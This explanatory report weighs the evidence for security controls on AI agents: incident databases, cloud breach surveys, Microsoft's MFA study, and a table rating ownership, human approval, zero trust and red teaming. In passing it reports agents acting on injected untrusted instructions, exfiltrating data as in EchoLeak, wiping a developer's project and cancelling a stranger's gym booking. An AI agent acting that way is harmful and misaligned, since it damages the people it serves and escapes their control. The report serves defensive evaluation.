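Verizon found that many of the year's publicised cloud breaches through third parties resulted from insecure logins or a failure to enforce least privilege. In one campaign, attackers took access tokens from Salesloft Drift, a plug-in for the sales platform Salesforce, and used them to steal customers' data. A procurement agent holds similar tokens, so the case is relevant even though it didn't involve an agent.

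Weak security settings are common. In one of Verizon's datasets, 37% of organisations had a cloud administrator account without multi-factor authentication. Finding the same fault among breached companies is therefore unsurprising, and a collection of breaches can't show how many companies had the fault and came to no harm.

Verizon's data are better at showing how hard least privilege is to achieve. Half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions at third parties remained unfixed after nearly eight months. Verizon considers it almost impossible to make well-informed decisions about least privilege in large cloud systems under normal time pressure. A control that works well in principle can still prevent few incidents because companies rarely finish implementing it.

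### What reaches an incident database

Incident databases record individual events, so they can show causes that survey percentages don't. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) examines 199 agent incidents and labels the root cause of each. Untrusted instructions, the cause behind prompt injection, account for 82 incidents, or 41%. But most of the catalogue consists of attacks that did no real damage. In 89 cases researchers demonstrated an attack on a product, 28 cases came from vendors' own evaluations, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports.

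Only 72 of the 199 caused harm in the wild. Of those, 62 had no attacker at all, and just two were prompt injections.

This result matters to anyone deciding what to buy, because a filter for hidden instructions would have been useless in nearly all the cases where somebody was harmed, while narrower permissions could have limited the damage whether or not there was an attacker. But the proportions depend heavily on what people notice and report. A developer whose agent wipes a project knows at once and may complain online. Data theft like EchoLeak's is easy to miss, and a company that found out would have reasons to keep quiet.

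*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path into a public database as a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and pass it to somebody who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its scope. If 60% of incidents got through each of these six stages, fewer than 5% would reach the database. The mistaken valve order would probably be filtered out early, because the company would blame the buyer, return the valves and tell no one.

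Counts over time have the same problem. Trout and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database relies on reports from the public and the press, so it receives more when AI is in the news and may receive fewer as AI failures become routine. Companies' own disclosures partly reflect how much they invest in detection. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) found that OpenAI had more recorded incidents than any company in its sample of US-listed firms except Alphabet, but also that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

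Some entries don't describe a single event. *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, covers a report in which 32% of organisations had breaches involving the interfaces between programs. According to the monitor's own explanation, the article describes no specific incident, so a researcher who counted entries would be counting a survey as an event.

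In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe a registry of 487 records from 2022 to 2026, every one of which a second reviewer checked. A generative AI agent acted in 336 of the records, and 81 of those involved actual harm. They warn that this 24% describes the make-up of their collection, not the risk of using agents. Incident databases are therefore good for finding types of failure that a company hasn't thought of, but they can't settle whether a control works, because they don't include the agents that caused no trouble.

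Mandatory reporting could help identify the causes of incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites the EU AI Act, which requires providers of AI with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and a draft code of practice that called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. These duties fall on the providers of the most powerful systems, so an ordinary company would record an agent's purchasing errors only in its own log.

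### Evidence from older security controls

Researchers have measured controls on ordinary software for much longer. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed the studies that test whether security measures work, because no authority collects this evidence and ranks the measures. Attack surface management, which means finding the systems that outsiders can reach and reducing their number, consistently came first. How quickly a company installs security updates came second.

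Both authors list an affiliation with Coalition, a cyber insurer. Coalition's commercial interest is less worrying than Teleport's because an insurer loses money if it misjudges which controls prevent claims. The affiliation may still have influenced which data the authors had and trusted.

Insurers' claims records have advantages over surveys. An insurer knows which customers made a claim and which didn't, usually asks about controls before it issues a policy, and decides whether each event qualifies for payment. The records still miss losses too small to claim and some of the riskiest applicants, whom insurers turn away. Customers may also exaggerate their controls to get a lower premium. AI agents have no such claims history yet, and an insurer that pays for an agent's mistake under silent coverage may record it as ordinary fraud.

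The strongest measurement of a single control is for multi-factor authentication. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), all Microsoft employees, studied business accounts on a Microsoft login system in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022 and decided whether an attacker had got into each one. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate the total number of compromises.

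| Accounts | Estimated share compromised |
|---|---|
| Without multi-factor authentication | 1.0071% |
| With multi-factor authentication | 0.0079% |

The risk of compromise was 99.22% lower for accounts with a second proof of identity. The study has a common definition of compromise, a count of the accounts at risk and a comparison, all of which agent surveys lack. It doesn't have random assignment, and organisations that require a second proof of identity are probably more careful in other ways. But the risk ratio is about 127, which gives an E-value of roughly 250. To explain the whole result, greater carefulness would have to be associated with both the use of a second proof and the risk of compromise by a factor of roughly 250 each, which is unlikely for any ordinary difference between organisations.

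Meyer and colleagues also studied 7,861 accounts that had multi-factor authentication and on which attackers had tried the account's leaked password. The second proof of identity stopped 98.6% of the attacks. This result depends less on comparing careful and careless organisations, because the attackers already had the correct password. Text-message codes failed 1.66% of the time, and codes or notifications from Microsoft's app failed about 1% of the time.

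Microsoft sells the login system it measured, but the effect is large enough to make bias a minor concern, and the method is open enough for others to criticise. The benefit is smaller against harder attacks. In a 2019 Google study that Meyer and colleagues cite, login checks stopped every automated attack and 96% of mass phishing, but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person.

### What transfers to agents

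The Microsoft result applies directly to the people who oversee an agent. Someone who logs in as the procurement agent's technical owner can widen its permissions, and someone who logs in as a buyer can approve its purchases. Protecting these accounts should work as well as protecting any other employee's account.

For an agent, the nearest equivalent to multi-factor authentication is a token tied to a private key. The mechanism is similar enough to expect a real benefit against stolen credentials. The 99% figure does not carry over, because it reflects how often criminals try stolen passwords and how rarely they can also get hold of the user's phone. Neither control stops prompt injection.

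The idea of attack surface management transfers well to agents. It would mean registering them, removing tools they don't use, and closing connections that let outsiders' text reach them. Fast updates should help with the software around the model, which is where Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw. They help less with the model itself, because attackers can reword their text.

The biggest difference is that older research on security controls mostly measures protection against attackers. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* suggests that most of the real harm from agents happens without an attacker. If so, the older research has little bearing on much of the problem. For example, checking that the person cancelling had made the booking would have kept the gym agent from cancelling a stranger's place, but multi-factor authentication would not have.

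### The best evidence for each element

Outcome data are even scarcer for ownership, red teaming and spending than for access. Teleport found that 43% of companies had no governance controls or only informal guidelines, but it doesn't publish the incident rates of companies with and without formal controls. InfoQ and Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* both made the result look worse by reporting that a further 21% had no controls, although the 43% already includes those companies.

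The Cloud Security Alliance survey that found the 47% incident rate also found that only 15% of organisations had defined owners for more than three-quarters of their agents, but it reports owners and incidents separately. NeuralTrust found that few companies red-team their agents. Neither finding shows whether the practice reduces incidents, so the table uses laboratory tests or evidence from ordinary security for several elements.

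| Element | Best evidence | Type | Direction | Size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Cloud Security Alliance's figures on owners and incidents | Survey | Unknown | Not measured | Doesn't compare companies with and without owners |
| Human approval | Tests with planted commands and unsafe requests, by Anthropic and by Hossain and colleagues | Controlled tests | Fewer harmful actions | People stopped 13.6% to about 76% | Artificial tasks |
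| Zero trust: least privilege | Teleport | Survey comparing companies | Fewer companies with incidents | 17% against 76% | Number of agents unknown, answers given after the incident |
| Zero trust: avoiding static credentials | Teleport | Survey comparing companies | Fewer companies with incidents | 47% against 67% | A modest confounder could explain it |
| Zero trust: stronger logins for people | Meyer and colleagues | Comparison of accounts | Fewer compromised accounts | 99.22% lower risk | Not about agents, no random assignment |
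| Zero trust: checking each action | Ma and colleagues' tests of CaMeL | Laboratory test | Fewer successful attacks | From 52.4% to 0% on one model | The agent also completed far fewer tasks |
| Continuous red teaming | Anthropic's results for successive models | Laboratory tests over time | Fewer successful attacks | From 5.5% to 2.0% between two models | Other changes to the models could explain it |
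| Spending priorities | Woods and Seymour | Review of studies on ordinary security | Some controls work better than others | Attack surface first, updates second | Doesn't test whether ranking by expected loss prevents incidents |
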